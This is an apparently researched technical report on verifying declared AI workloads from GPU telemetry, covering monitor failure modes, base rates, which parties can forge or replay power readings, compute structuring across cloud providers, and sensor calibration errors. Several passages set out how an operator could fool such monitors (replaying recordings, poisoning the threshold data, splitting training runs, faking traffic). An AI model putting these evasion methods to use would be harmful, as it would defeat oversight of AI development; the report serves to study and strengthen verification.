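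### Seven conditions

At least seven conditions must hold before the published accuracy can describe a monitor in use. The list is not an established standard. It combines requirements that Rahman and Tajdari state with others that follow from the chain from workload to verdict.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. The sensor measures correctly. | The power reading is wrong although the operator is honest. |
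| 2. Nobody alters the value before it reaches the verifier. | The driver reports 300 watts for a chip that draws 650. |
| 3. The value is current. | The operator replays yesterday's inference. |
| 4. The value comes from the stated chip. | A chip running inference answers for one that is training. |
| 5. No chips or periods are missing. | Training runs on an unregistered chip, or while the monitor is off. |
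| 6. Nobody has altered the monitor's code. | A substitute classifier labels everything as inference. |
| 7. The test workloads resemble the real ones. | A common type of inference was absent from the test and triggers false alarms. |

Rahman and Tajdari ask for a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed telemetry, and a secure startup process for the monitoring software. Together these address conditions 2, 3, 4 and 6. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the operator cannot switch off the polling of a monitored chip, which covers part of condition 5 but not chips that the verifier doesn't know about. These protections cannot correct a faulty sensor or an unrepresentative test.

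The last condition can fail even when the readings are genuine. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into an NVIDIA H200 with a probe that software on the chip cannot influence. He applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had built from recordings of the same GPU model. Gargiulo and Kulp had reported 97 percent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work. The version built with examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every window of prefill (prompt processing). The version built without those examples flagged only 2.4 percent of prefill windows but missed one of the three runs completely. Kimpson's equipment differed somewhat from theirs, which may explain part of the gap between these results and the published accuracy.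 Still, a verifier could not have predicted either result from the published figure alone.

### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which a monitor raises alarms about permitted work, from silent ones, in which it misses training without raising such alarms. He built a monitor that learns from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. When the recordings left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, a loud failure that any verifier would notice.

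A slightly different mistake was much worse. Kimpson again left idle periods out of the recordings that the monitor learned from, but included them in the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. The idle periods looked unfamiliar to the monitor, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training too. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test. It also raised no alarm on permitted work, and nothing in its output showed that anything was wrong.

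Kimpson's remedy is a positive control, in which the verifier runs a known training job and checks that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of such a job, and the broken one flagged 0.17 percent. But a control that is too easy to pass can give false reassurance. In another test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold, as a dishonest operator might. This hid one of the runs in which training shared the chip with inference, yet the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training.

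Replay also causes a silent failure, and positive controls are less useful against it. An operator who knows a control is running can send genuine readings until it ends, then resume replaying the recording. The control would have to look like any other job to the operator, which is hard to arrange when the operator schedules the jobs.

This limits what a verifier can learn from a monitor that stays quiet. Let c be the probability that an operator who trains secretly also manages to substitute the readings. Even with a perfect classifier, the monitor stays quiet with probability c at a site with secret training, and it always stays quiet at an honest site. By Bayes' rule, a quiet record therefore multiplies the odds of secret training by c. If c is 0.2, a verifier who initially put the probability of secret training at 10 percent should still put it at about 2 percent. A less accurate classifier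 would lower the probability by less. Since even a perfect classifier can't lower it further, the verifier has to reduce c by protecting the readings.

### What a flag shows

Even if all seven conditions hold, most flags can be wrong when training is rare. If training occupies 1 percent of windows, the published rates would give about 99 correct flags and 303 false ones per 10,000 windows, so about 25 percent of flags would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.39 percent of flags were correct, largely because more than half of the test data was training.

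Security researchers call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that software for detecting computer break-ins needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, because break-ins are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with a few at one in a thousand. If training fills 1 percent of windows, about half of the flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred, and about 91 percent at one in a thousand.

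A verifier can also wait for repeated flags. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it has flagged three of the last five windows. If false positives were independent of one another, this rule would reduce the false positive rate from 3.06 percent to about 0.03 percent, and about 97 percent of alarms would be correct. The rule would barely help if the same few inference programs caused most false positives, and the published results do not show whether this is the case.

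A persistent alarm may not mean that anyone has trained a model. Kimpson and colleagues searched simulated data-center power for the regular rhythm of training steps. They note that other loads with a similar rhythm also trigger the detector, and these could include large batches of inference or scientific software that repeats a loop. Their detector also flagged a job that ran every training step but discarded each weight update, so the model never changed. They compare an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but do not treat as proof of a violation.

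A correct flag does not mean that the training is dangerous. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives the same label to a small image classifier and a language model with 70 billion parameters. To apply a rule about large runs, the verifier must also work out which chips belong to the same job, how long the job lasted and how much computing it used. To judge the risk, the verifier would need information about the resulting model, which telemetry cannot provide if it excludes code and data. A flag also cannot prevent anything unless someone has the authority and willingness to act on it.

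### Collecting untrusted telemetry anyway

Gargiulo accepts that operators can forge or replay counters, but he thinks researchers should start collecting them now. He wants to begin with publicly funded clusters, which would send their labelled telemetry to a shared observatory. The chips already produce these readings, so the clusters would need little extra equipment. The observatory could add better evidence later, such as measurements from network taps and power probes, and might eventually develop common standards that several countries accept.

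Gargiulo's model is Galmon, a volunteer project that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, and the official channels gave little explanation. Within about two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers that publicly tracked the satellites' clocks and orbits. They needed no treaty, because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the European Union publishes the signal format. Gargiulo concludes that independent measurement can develop quickly once a signal is public and people know how to read it.

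The analogy is weaker for GPUs, as he acknowledges. Nobody was trying to deceive Galmon's volunteers. Galileo's operators also cannot hide its signal without shutting down the service, whereas GPU telemetry stays inside the data center unless the operator chooses to release it. A voluntary scheme would therefore mostly attract the operators nobody is worried about. It could do harm if an AI company joined to look cooperative and then argued that voluntary reporting was enough.

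Gargiulo replies that the observatory is meant to show what real clusters look like and give researchers and governments something to build on, not to verify suspicious operators. That is a reasonable aim, and the labelled data would help most with condition 7. The data would not stop forgery, and the published recordings of permitted work could be used for replays, although an operator with its own GPUs can already make such recordings.

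## How a reading travels from the chip to the verifier, and who can change it

A power reading passes through at least eight steps between the chip and the verifier's files, and several parties control different steps. Whether the verifier can rely on the reading depends on which steps the inspected party controls.

### The path of one power reading

Suppose that a GPU draws 650 watts while it trains a model. The reading takes this route:

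| Step | What happens there | Who normally controls it | Condition it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board sensor | Measures the electrical power | The vendor that designed the board, and anyone who can open the server | The sensor measures correctly |
| GPU firmware | Turns the measurement into a number | The chip vendor | Nobody alters the value; the value is current |
| Kernel driver | Fetches the number from the GPU | The administrator of the operating system | Nobody alters the value; it is current and comes from the stated chip |
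| NVML library | Hands the number to programs | The same administrator | The same conditions as the driver |
| Polling agent | Asks for a reading every second and notes the time and the chip | Whoever runs the monitor, if the administrator leaves it alone | No chips or periods are missing |
| Feature code and classifier | Turn readings into a verdict | Whoever runs the computer they are on | Nobody has altered the monitor's code; the test workloads resemble the real ones |
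| Network | Carries readings or verdicts to the verifier | The operator, as far as the edge of its site | Nobody alters the value; it is current; none are missing |
| Verifier's record | Stores what arrives | The verifier | No chips or periods are missing |

According to NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_power_usage*, NVML gives power in milliwatts. A program that requests the reading gets only a whole number, such as 650,000, with no signature, time or serial number. The polling agent has to add the time and the chip's identity. If someone changes 650,000 to 300,000 at a later step, no one can tell from the number alone.

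Firmware is the built-in software that runs on the GPU itself. The sample output in NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance* lists firmware versions separately from the driver version, because the driver runs on the host, the computer that contains the GPU. Monfared and colleagues note that GPU firmware is closed-source and signed by the vendor. The signature lets the chip reject altered firmware, but it covers only the code, so it does not protect the firmware's readings after they leave the chip.

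NVML gets its values through the kernel driver, the part of the operating system that communicates with the GPU. Anyone with software privilege, meaning administrator-level control of the operating system, drivers or virtualization layer, decides which driver runs. Rahman writes in a project description on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding, that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries could let an evader feed false readings to his classifier. He adds that any operating system running alongside the workload has the same problem. His next project uses sensors outside the chip.

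Readings can also fail to arrive. NVIDIA lists error codes that an NVML call can return instead of a value, including one for a GPU the host can no longer reach. Honest sites have hardware faults too, so a verifier can't treat every gap as cheating. It would have to set a limit on gaps, and an operator could train during the allowed gaps, although a low limit would leave little time to do so.

A verifier could easily collect the raw readings and run the classifier itself, instead of running it on the monitored machine. Nine readings a second at four bytes each come to 36 bytes per second per chip, so 100,000 chips would send only 3.6 megabytes per second. With this arrangement, the operator could not replace the classifier or study a secret one, but it could still falsify the readings. The verifier would also learn more about the operator's business from raw readings than from a verdict.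 Rahman and Tajdari instead ask for a secure startup process that protects the classifier on the monitored machine. They also mention an "absolute worst-case scenario" in which a developer infiltrates the regulator and installs a classifier with a hidden flaw. Running the classifier at the verifier's end would not prevent that.

### Tenants in containers, virtual machines and whole servers

A container packages a program with the files it needs but normally shares the host machine's operating system. A tenant using a container can disguise training, but the provider keeps control of the operating system and the driver. If the polling agent runs outside the container and the tenant can't break out, the tenant can't change the readings.

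Some containers instead run inside a virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself, as Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata* describes. The driver is then in that virtual machine, so the tenant's control over the driver depends on who administers the virtual machine.

A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, called the guest. A program called a hypervisor runs one or more virtual machines on a physical server, called the host. Tenants who rent a virtual machine normally have administrator rights inside it. Whether they can also change the telemetry depends on how the provider connects the GPU. People usually assume they can't, because the provider controls the hypervisor and the host.

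With pass-through, the provider assigns an entire GPU to one virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through*, only the driver inside that virtual machine then has access to the GPU. VMware, which makes a widely used hypervisor, also says that pass-through works without any third-party driver in the hypervisor. NVIDIA says that its nvidia-smi tool doesn't list a passed-through GPU in the hypervisor and that the provider cannot monitor the GPU's performance from there, so only software inside the tenant's virtual machine can do so.

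Pass-through is common. Google Cloud's *About GPU instances* states that Google uses it for most GPU workloads, giving customers' machines "direct control over GPUs and their memory." Customers get even more control over machines with NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which Google recommends for training and serving large models. Google Cloud offers these machines only as bare metal, which means the customer rents a whole server and no Google hypervisor runs between the customer's software and the hardware.

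A tenant with direct access to a GPU therefore normally controls its driver, NVML and any polling agent that uses them. Such a tenant can forge readings from the GPUs it rents much as an operator can. This is a problem for proposals that rely on cloud providers, because a customer training a very large model is more likely to rent whole machines than a container on a machine someone else manages. NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs on container platforms has the same problem. It can collect telemetry with a program called DCGM Exporter, but in the setup NVIDIA describes, this program also runs inside the guest.

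A provider could keep control by administering the virtual machines itself and giving customers only containers, but some customers would object to losing control of their systems. Even with pass-through, the provider has billing records, network measurements and meters on the power supply. NVIDIA mentions an "out of band" interface for setting a GPU's power limit, which bypasses the host's operating system, and a provider may be able to read some values the same way. But a monitor that relied on these sources would differ from the one Rahman and Tajdari tested and would probably have fewer signals, so someone would have to measure its accuracy separately.

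Providers can also divide one GPU among several virtual machines with NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. The hypervisor then has its own access to the chip. According to NVIDIA, the provider can see once a second how much of the chip's computing capacity and memory bandwidth each virtual GPU uses. The provider regains control of the telemetry, but power and temperature readings become harder to interpret. They cover the whole chip, so when several customers share it, the provider can't easily tell whose work caused a change. This matters little for rules on large training runs, because those runs use whole GPUs.

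### Operators, firmware, physical access and the vendor

An operator controls the path from the driver to the edge of its network on every machine it administers. It can forge or replay readings, leave machines out, or present one chip's readings as another's. It normally can't change the firmware, but it doesn't need to, because it can change the reading after it leaves the firmware.

A party that can change the firmware could falsify a reading before any other software receives it, so a verifier that ran its own operating system, driver and agent on the machine would still record false values. Signed readings would not help if the altered firmware produced the signatures. Few parties could change the firmware, because they would need the vendor's signing key, a flaw in the chip's signature check, or help from inside the vendor. This attack is mainly a concern when the operator is a state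 or has state support.

Someone with physical access to a server could interfere with the sensor to make genuine firmware report a wrong measurement, or move a registered GPU to another site. Cloud tenants almost never have this access, but operators always do, and could also use it to attack protections meant to restrain them. Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing, a mode that protects customers' data from the host, does not claim to resist advanced physical attacks. This limit may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider's staff but worries about its software. It is a much bigger gap for a regulator, because the suspected party has the chips in its own building.

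The chip vendor writes the firmware, the driver and NVML, and holds the signing keys, so any verifier that uses NVML has to trust the vendor. A regulator in the vendor's home country may find this acceptable, since the company would lose a lot if anyone caught it falsifying readings. Trust would be harder in an agreement between rival states, where one side would rely on closed software from a company that the other side might be able to pressure. The vendor also can't simply do the monitoring itself because, as Monfared and colleagues note, it can't see how a GPU is used once it has sold the chip.

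### The two evaders in Rahman and Tajdari's study

Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud tenant who hides training from the provider and a hardware operator who hides it from an outside regulator. The tenant controls only ordinary programs, while the operator controls all the software and decides when each job runs.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot turn off the polling or tamper with the counter values at the hardware level, and that it cannot insert invented telemetry into the channel to the monitor. They say software alone can't enforce either assumption, so the chips would need added protection. They call the two assumptions the minimum guarantees on which their results depend.

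Under these assumptions, both evaders have to make the chip's real activity look like something else, so Rahman and Tajdari can test both with one set of disguises. They expect a disguise designed for one evader to work reasonably well for the other because the energy needed for training constrains both. This is plausible for disguises, but the assumptions remove the most important difference between the evaders, which is that the operator can change the readings and the tenant supposedly can't.

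A provider whose tenants use containers runs the driver and the agent itself, so the assumptions hold without new hardware and it has little reason to suspect the readings. It still has to check whether its customers' work resembles the test workloads. A regulator monitoring an operator can't apply the published detection rates until something the operator doesn't control protects the readings.

Pass-through tenants don't fit either description. Rahman and Tajdari say that the tenant controls "user-space software," meaning ordinary programs, but not the host's operating system. Their description leaves out the guest operating system, where a passed-through GPU's driver runs. A tenant who administers the guest has the operator's power over the telemetry, so a provider can't apply the published results to such a tenant without further protection.

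Rahman and Tajdari list seven of the nine GPU models in their study as cloud machines, so they were tenants on those machines. They presumably read NVML from inside them, as an evader with the same access could.

### Four cases of trust in the host and the GPU

Monfared and colleagues study what a verifier can still learn when it cannot rely on the counters. They sort the possible situations into four cases, according to whether the host and the GPU are trustworthy:

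| Case | Host | GPU | What the verifier can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untrusted | Untrusted | No telemetry or attestation, only the effects of work on timing |
| 2 | Trusted within a protected area | Untrusted | Properly generated challenges and records of the answers, but not the GPU's behavior |
| 3 | In the vendor's confidential computing mode | In the same mode | A private workload and basic protection of telemetry, but no guaranteed account of how the GPU is used |
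| 4 | Trusted | Untrusted | Rough measurements made by the host |

The protected area in case 2 is a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Case 4 could arise when a government secures its own servers but doesn't trust the GPUs inside them. Monfared and colleagues focus on case 1, the hardest, and propose timed test computations that run more slowly when other work competes for the GPU. They say the results indicate use but don't prove it.

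The table leaves out a provider monitoring tenants in containers, because such a provider trusts both its own host and the GPU. It also leaves out a regulator whose chips have the protections that Rahman and Tajdari want, who would distrust the host but trust the GPU to give a genuine reading. Case 3 comes closest to the regulator's situation, but vendors designed confidential computing to keep a customer's data secret, not to tell a third party how much a chip is used and for what. Monfared and colleagues similarly point out that attestation tools can verify a workload's origin and isolation, but not how it uses the hardware.

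Without added protection, a regulator has to assume case 1 if the operator might have changed the firmware. If the operator couldn't have changed it, the GPU's original readings are genuine, but that helps the regulator little because it receives them only through the operator's host. Rahman and Tajdari regard the two studies as complementary. Theirs estimates what a monitor could achieve if the counters were protected, and the other investigates what remains possible if they aren't.

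### Training split across several providers

Compute structuring is splitting a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. The term is an analogy to splitting a large financial transaction into small ones so that banks won't report it. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could probably detect compute structuring.

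One tactic is to train in stages, with each new job continuing from the partly trained weights of the last. A developer can also train copies of the model in parallel at several sites that regularly exchange updates, or disguise training as other work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that it looks like a public chatbot.

The proposed method has two steps. First, each provider compares every large job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job counts as training if it reaches all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. It counts as "potentially training" if it reaches only one or two. Second, software adds up each customer's suspected training jobs across providers, combining jobs that follow one another and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high,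 someone investigates.

The thresholds depend on the rule being enforced. For a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest treating a single job as suspicious once it reaches 10^24 operations. About 600 H100s would reach that level in 90 days at the speed Heim and colleagues estimated for the chip.

They would set the speed threshold so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. They assume that by then the rest of the field would have moved on. Using three years and 10^26 operations, the threshold is

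10^26 / (3 × 365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second,

or about 4,900 H100s working at the speed in Heim and colleagues' estimate.

Suppose a developer rents 15,000 H100s for a year, 3,000 from each of five providers, which is enough for slightly more than 10^26 operations. Each provider sees only its own 3,000 chips, which are below the speed threshold, and about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the reporting threshold. The five jobs together exceed both thresholds.

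The method can tolerate some mistakes. If only two of the five providers recognize their jobs as possible training, those jobs still add up to 6,000 chips, which is above the speed threshold, so the developer has to fool at least four providers. But the providers' mistakes may not be independent. The developer would use its best disguise everywhere, and if the providers all used similar classifiers, a disguise that fooled one would probably fool the others.

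Seferis and Fist argue that masking can only add activity to a training job, and can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth the job needs. This is a strong argument for their thresholds. A provider can use the rented hardware and the rental period to estimate how many operations were possible, and can measure traffic between servers on its own network. Neither method needs readings from inside the tenant's virtual machine, so this rough classification still works with pass-through.

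It is not very precise, though, because a large chatbot service could easily pass one of the thresholds and count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because missing a dangerous training run would be worse and few customers operate at this scale.

Rahman and Tajdari see a greater need for accurate classification, writing that the defense against compute structuring "collapses" if tenants can disguise their training from the provider. This overstates the problem for the rough method, since each job in the example passes 10^24 operations and remains suspicious however well the developer disguises it. But providers would probably want a finer classifier to clear the many large customers who only run inference. If that classifier cleared a disguised training job, the job would not be counted in the total. Forged readings from a pass-through tenant could do the most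 damage by fooling this classifier.

Identity checks are another weak point. The method adds up jobs by customer, so five companies that secretly belong to one developer would look like five smaller customers. Seferis and Fist assume that providers know who their customers are and share this information with each other or a regulator. They consider this technically easy because they expect fewer than ten companies to be able to host frontier training, but they acknowledge that countries would find it difficult to agree.

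Parallel training with almost no communication could also defeat the method, and Seferis and Fist identify this as its only failure case. They cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, but those used models of at most a billion parameters on four servers with eight GPUs each. They argue that traffic would still be visible in a frontier run. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates is 2 terabytes, so a 500-fold reduction would leave an average of 4 gigabytes per training step. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and better techniques could weaken this argument.

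Finally, the method depends on honest providers. A provider that wanted to protect a customer could leave that customer's jobs out of its reports. An AI company with a large enough data center of its own does not have to split its training, and a regulator would then depend on the company's account of its workloads.

### Which party can change which step

The table shows what each kind of access allows on its own. "Yes" means that a party with that access can change the reading or verdict at that step. One party may have several kinds of access, as an operator usually does with physical access and administrator rights. The entries apply to a setup in which the classifier runs on the monitored machine and the chips have no protection beyond signed firmware.

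| Step | Tenant in a container | Tenant with pass-through or a whole server | Operator with administrator rights | Party able to change firmware | Party with physical access | Chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board sensor | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, before sale |
| GPU firmware | No | No | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Kernel driver | No | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
| NVML library | No | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
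| Polling agent | No | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Feature code and classifier | No | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Network | No | Its own traffic only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Verifier's record | No | No | No | No | No | No |

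## Errors in counters that nobody has tampered with

A reading that is protected from the operator can still be inaccurate. The sensor may be slightly off or may not have been measuring at the relevant moment, and some values do not mean what their names suggest. Engineers who study GPU energy use have documented these errors in detail. Security researchers have worked with counters in ordinary processors for longer, trying since at least 2013 to recognize malicious software from the readings, but their early results held up badly.

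### High utilization with little arithmetic

A chip at 100 percent utilization may be doing only a small part of the arithmetic it could do. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that training jobs on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20 percent of the theoretical maximum arithmetic rate over two weeks. They consider 35 to 50 percent healthy.

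Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA use a measure that tracks actual arithmetic more closely. They take the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices) are active and multiply it by the clock speed relative to its maximum. If the tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent. In one training run on 256 H100s, this measure was unexpectedly low because someone had left on a debugging setting that kept the tensor cores idle for most of each step. Removing the setting raised the measure 2.5-fold. A monitor that identifies training by busy arithmetic units could have missed this run.

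NVIDIA's DCGM tool measures tensor activity without slowing the job, according to Pedersen and colleagues. A monitor could therefore probably add this measurement to the nine slow signals without the large overhead of a debugging profiler.

The same study shows that an honest declaration can be very wrong. Training software often estimates a job's arithmetic from a formula based on the model's design. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 percent of the theoretical maximum, while the hardware counters indicated 26 percent. After the formula was corrected, the software reported 18 percent, so its first figure had been almost three times the corrected one. If a rule set a threshold in operations, such as 10^26, an operator could honestly misjudge whether its run exceeded it.

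### What a power reading leaves out

Rahman and Tajdari expect an evader to have particular trouble hiding the energy that training uses, so errors in the power reading deserve the most attention. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, up to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between high and low power at chosen intervals and recorded how the reported power changed. For the 20 or so GPUs they had physical access to, they also placed a separate meter between the power supply and the card, which took 5,000 measurements a second.

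On recent chips, the reported value changes only about every 100 milliseconds. To find out how much of that time each value covers, Yang and colleagues switched the power up and down at almost the same pace as the updates. A value that averaged the whole interval would stay flat, halfway between high and low, and on one setting of the RTX 3090 (a consumer card) it did. On the A100 it swung up and down, which meant that each value covered only part of the interval. They then calculated which averaging window best reproduced the readings:

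| Chip | Type of reading | New value every | Time each value covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Standard | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | Standard | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| RTX 3090 | Standard, with recent drivers | 100 ms | 1 second |
| RTX 3090 | "Instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| H100 | Standard | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100 | "Instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms |

The A100 measures its own power draw only a quarter of the time. When Yang and colleagues ran the same short computation four times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

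A worked example shows how this happens. Suppose that an A100 measures its power during the first 25 milliseconds of every 100. It draws 150 watts, except for a burst of heavy computation at 350 watts that starts at 30 milliseconds and ends at 90. The true average over the interval is

(60 × 350 + 40 × 150) / 100 = 270 watts,

but the chip reports 150, because the burst began after the measurement stopped and ended before the next one started. A 60-millisecond burst that starts at a random moment has a 15 percent chance of escaping the sensor completely. For a monitor that polls once a second, the chance is much higher. It collects only one of the ten values the chip produces each second, which covers 25 of 1,000 milliseconds, so it misses such a burst 91.5 percent of the time.

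Missing one burst hardly matters to a verifier looking for training that lasts weeks. If a burst occurred at a random moment in every second, about 300 of the 3,600 readings in an hour would include part of one. The errors are more serious when the workload repeats at a regular pace, because the sensor may then sample the same part of the cycle each time, which engineers call aliasing.

Suppose a training loop draws 400 watts for a quarter of a second and 200 watts for the next quarter. An H100's standard reading averages two cycles and gives a steady 300 watts. An A100 polled exactly once a second could report 400 watts every time or 200 watts every time, depending on when polling began. If the loop is slightly irregular, the A100's readings will jump between the two values, with a standard deviation of about 100 watts. The same job can therefore look steady on one chip and highly variable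 on another, and variability in power is one of the features Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses.

For most of the chips in Yang and colleagues' study, the sampling gap is probably small. NVIDIA says that the standard NVML power function returns a one-second average on Ampere and later generations, except for the chip in the A100, so a monitor that polls once a second misses almost nothing. What goes into the average is less clear. Yang and colleagues describe it as a running average of the "instant" value, and if that is right, the H100's average also reflects power draw during only a quarter of the time.

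A software update can also change what a reading means. On RTX 3090 cards and similar models, the standard power value was averaged over one second until March 2023. One driver version then shortened this to 100 milliseconds, and later versions restored it. A classifier trained on data from the older driver would have received noticeably more variable data from the 100-millisecond version.

The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" GPU power reading also included the power used by the CPU and apparently by the CPU's memory. The Alps cluster, which Gargiulo suggested as a source of public telemetry, uses these chips. Its operators would have to say which power reading they had published, because the two readings would differ considerably for the same job.

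NVML has another function that may avoid the sampling problem. It returns the total energy the GPU has used since the driver was last loaded, so a monitor can take two readings and calculate the average power between them:

average power = (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

If a chip's total energy counter rises by 18,000 joules in 30 seconds, its average power was 600 watts. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on this counter because one-second power averages are too slow to capture short periods of text generation. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) uses the same calculation on AMD chips, whose power readings also smooth out short spikes. The nine signals in Rahman and Tajdari's study do not include total energy. It would be easy to add, but a verifier would first have to check that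 the chip counts energy without gaps.

### Calibration, temperature and clock speed

Yang and colleagues also held GPUs at several constant levels of power and compared the reported values with their own meter. On each card the two were almost perfectly related by a straight line,

reported power = a × true power + b,

but a was not exactly 1. It differed from card to card, even among cards of the same model, and the error was usually within 5 percent. The documentation for nvidia-smi claimed an accuracy of 5 watts, whereas 5 percent of an H100's 700 watts is 35 watts. The likely cause is a small resistor on the board that the sensor uses to measure current, since manufacturers guarantee resistors only to within a certain percentage.

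Two untampered H100s that both draw 600 watts could therefore give readings of 570 and 630. This would matter for a rule that compared power with a fixed limit, but it matters much less for features that describe the shape of the signal. If every reading x becomes ax + b, each deviation from the mean is multiplied by a. Autocorrelation has a product of two deviations in both its numerator and its denominator, so a² cancels. The coefficient of variation is also unaffected when b is zero. This is another reason to leave absolute levels out of the forest that separates training from inference, as Rahman and Tajdari suggest.

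Calibration errors also affect estimates of a site's total energy use. If the errors of 100,000 chips are independent, they nearly cancel, and a 5 percent error per chip shrinks to about 0.02 percent of the total. If the whole batch has a similar bias, the error stays near 5 percent, which is as much power as 5,000 chips use. Yang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, but they had too few cards of each model to rule one out.

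Power also depends on temperature, so the same job can give different readings on a cool chip and a hot one. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy used in training, pauses for five seconds between measurements because heat from one test would distort the next. A data center can't pause like this, and its chips may run hotter or cooler than those a verifier used to build its classifier.

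Clock speed varies even under a constant workload. Pedersen and colleagues recorded clock speeds between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, with a standard deviation of 32 MHz, while an H100 repeated the same large matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's chips report the speed at one instant, not an average. The mean of 30 independent readings would typically be off by 32/√30, or about 6 MHz, so a 30-second window gives a good estimate of the average speed. The highest and lowest readings in that window are much less reliable.

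Pedersen and colleagues also tested a GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation. Estimates of arithmetic activity from readings taken every 30 seconds for 50 minutes differed by less than 0.22 percentage points from estimates based on readings taken every second. But they did not test the power sensor, and the newest generation in Yang and colleagues' sample was Hopper, so the calibration figures may not apply to the B200, the largest chip in Rahman and Tajdari's study.

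### Early success in detecting malware

Ordinary processors (CPUs) have performance counters too. These count events such as cache misses, when the processor needs data that its small, fast memory doesn't hold, and branch mispredictions, when it wrongly predicts which instruction will come next. A processor can count hundreds of types of event, but typically only a handful at a time.

In 2013, Demme and colleagues proposed using these counts to recognize malware. They assumed that all variants of a malware family have to do similar things, however much their writers change the code. For example, a program that steals location data must collect it in every version. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Demme and colleagues tested this on Android and Linux systems and reached 90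 percent accuracy with standard methods such as decision trees. Their reasoning resembles the energy argument for GPUs.

Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2014), in *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features*, tried to detect previously unseen malware. They recorded counts from Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader during normal use, including visits to popular websites and 800 PDF files from the web, and used a one-class method to learn what normal counts looked like. They then tested the detector by attacking the programs with a standard security-testing toolkit. They read the counters every 512,000 instructions and flagged periods that looked unusual.

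For Internet Explorer, their detector caught 100 percent of the periods in which an attack was under way, with 1.1 percent false positives, and the monitoring slowed the computer by only 1.5 percent. These detection figures are better than the GPU classifier's 98.9 and 3.06 percent, but they are less impressive in practice. At one instruction per clock tick, the 2.7 GHz processor in the test would complete about 5,300 periods a second. If the false-positive rate applies to single periods, the detector would raise around 58 false flags per second of normal work. It could wait for several flags, but an attack lasted only about 20 periods, so it would have just a few milliseconds of evidence.

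Tang and colleagues were fairly careful in their claims. They noted that an attack changed the counts so little that they had to amplify the differences mathematically and combine several samples. They also found that malware imitating normal behavior could lower detection performance by up to 6.5 percent, and they recommended the detector only as one part of a larger defense.

### What stricter tests found

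Later researchers questioned whether these results would hold outside the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues (2018) ran programs directly on ordinary machines, rather than in the virtual machines common in earlier work, and tested their classifiers on programs absent from the training data. If recordings of one program appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognizing that program, without learning anything general about malware.

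According to Kosasih (2023) in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the counters could not be used to tell malware from harmless software, and that earlier successes came from optimistic assumptions and unrealistic experiments. Zhou and colleagues also doubted the basic idea of detecting malware with counters. Whether a program is malicious depends on what it does for or to its user, and they saw no reason why this should cause a particular number of cache misses. For example, a backup program and ransomware may both read and encrypt every file on a disk.

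Das and colleagues (2019) identified two problems with the counts. First, the same program can produce different counts on identical runs, for example because the contents of the cache depend on what the processor was doing earlier. Second, events from one program can contaminate the count for another. The counting hardware doesn't distinguish between programs, so software has to separate the counts each time the processor switches programs, and mistakes in doing so cause contamination. Kosasih reports that, according to Das and colleagues, shifts of only 1 to 5 percent in the counts can make security classifiers perform poorly.

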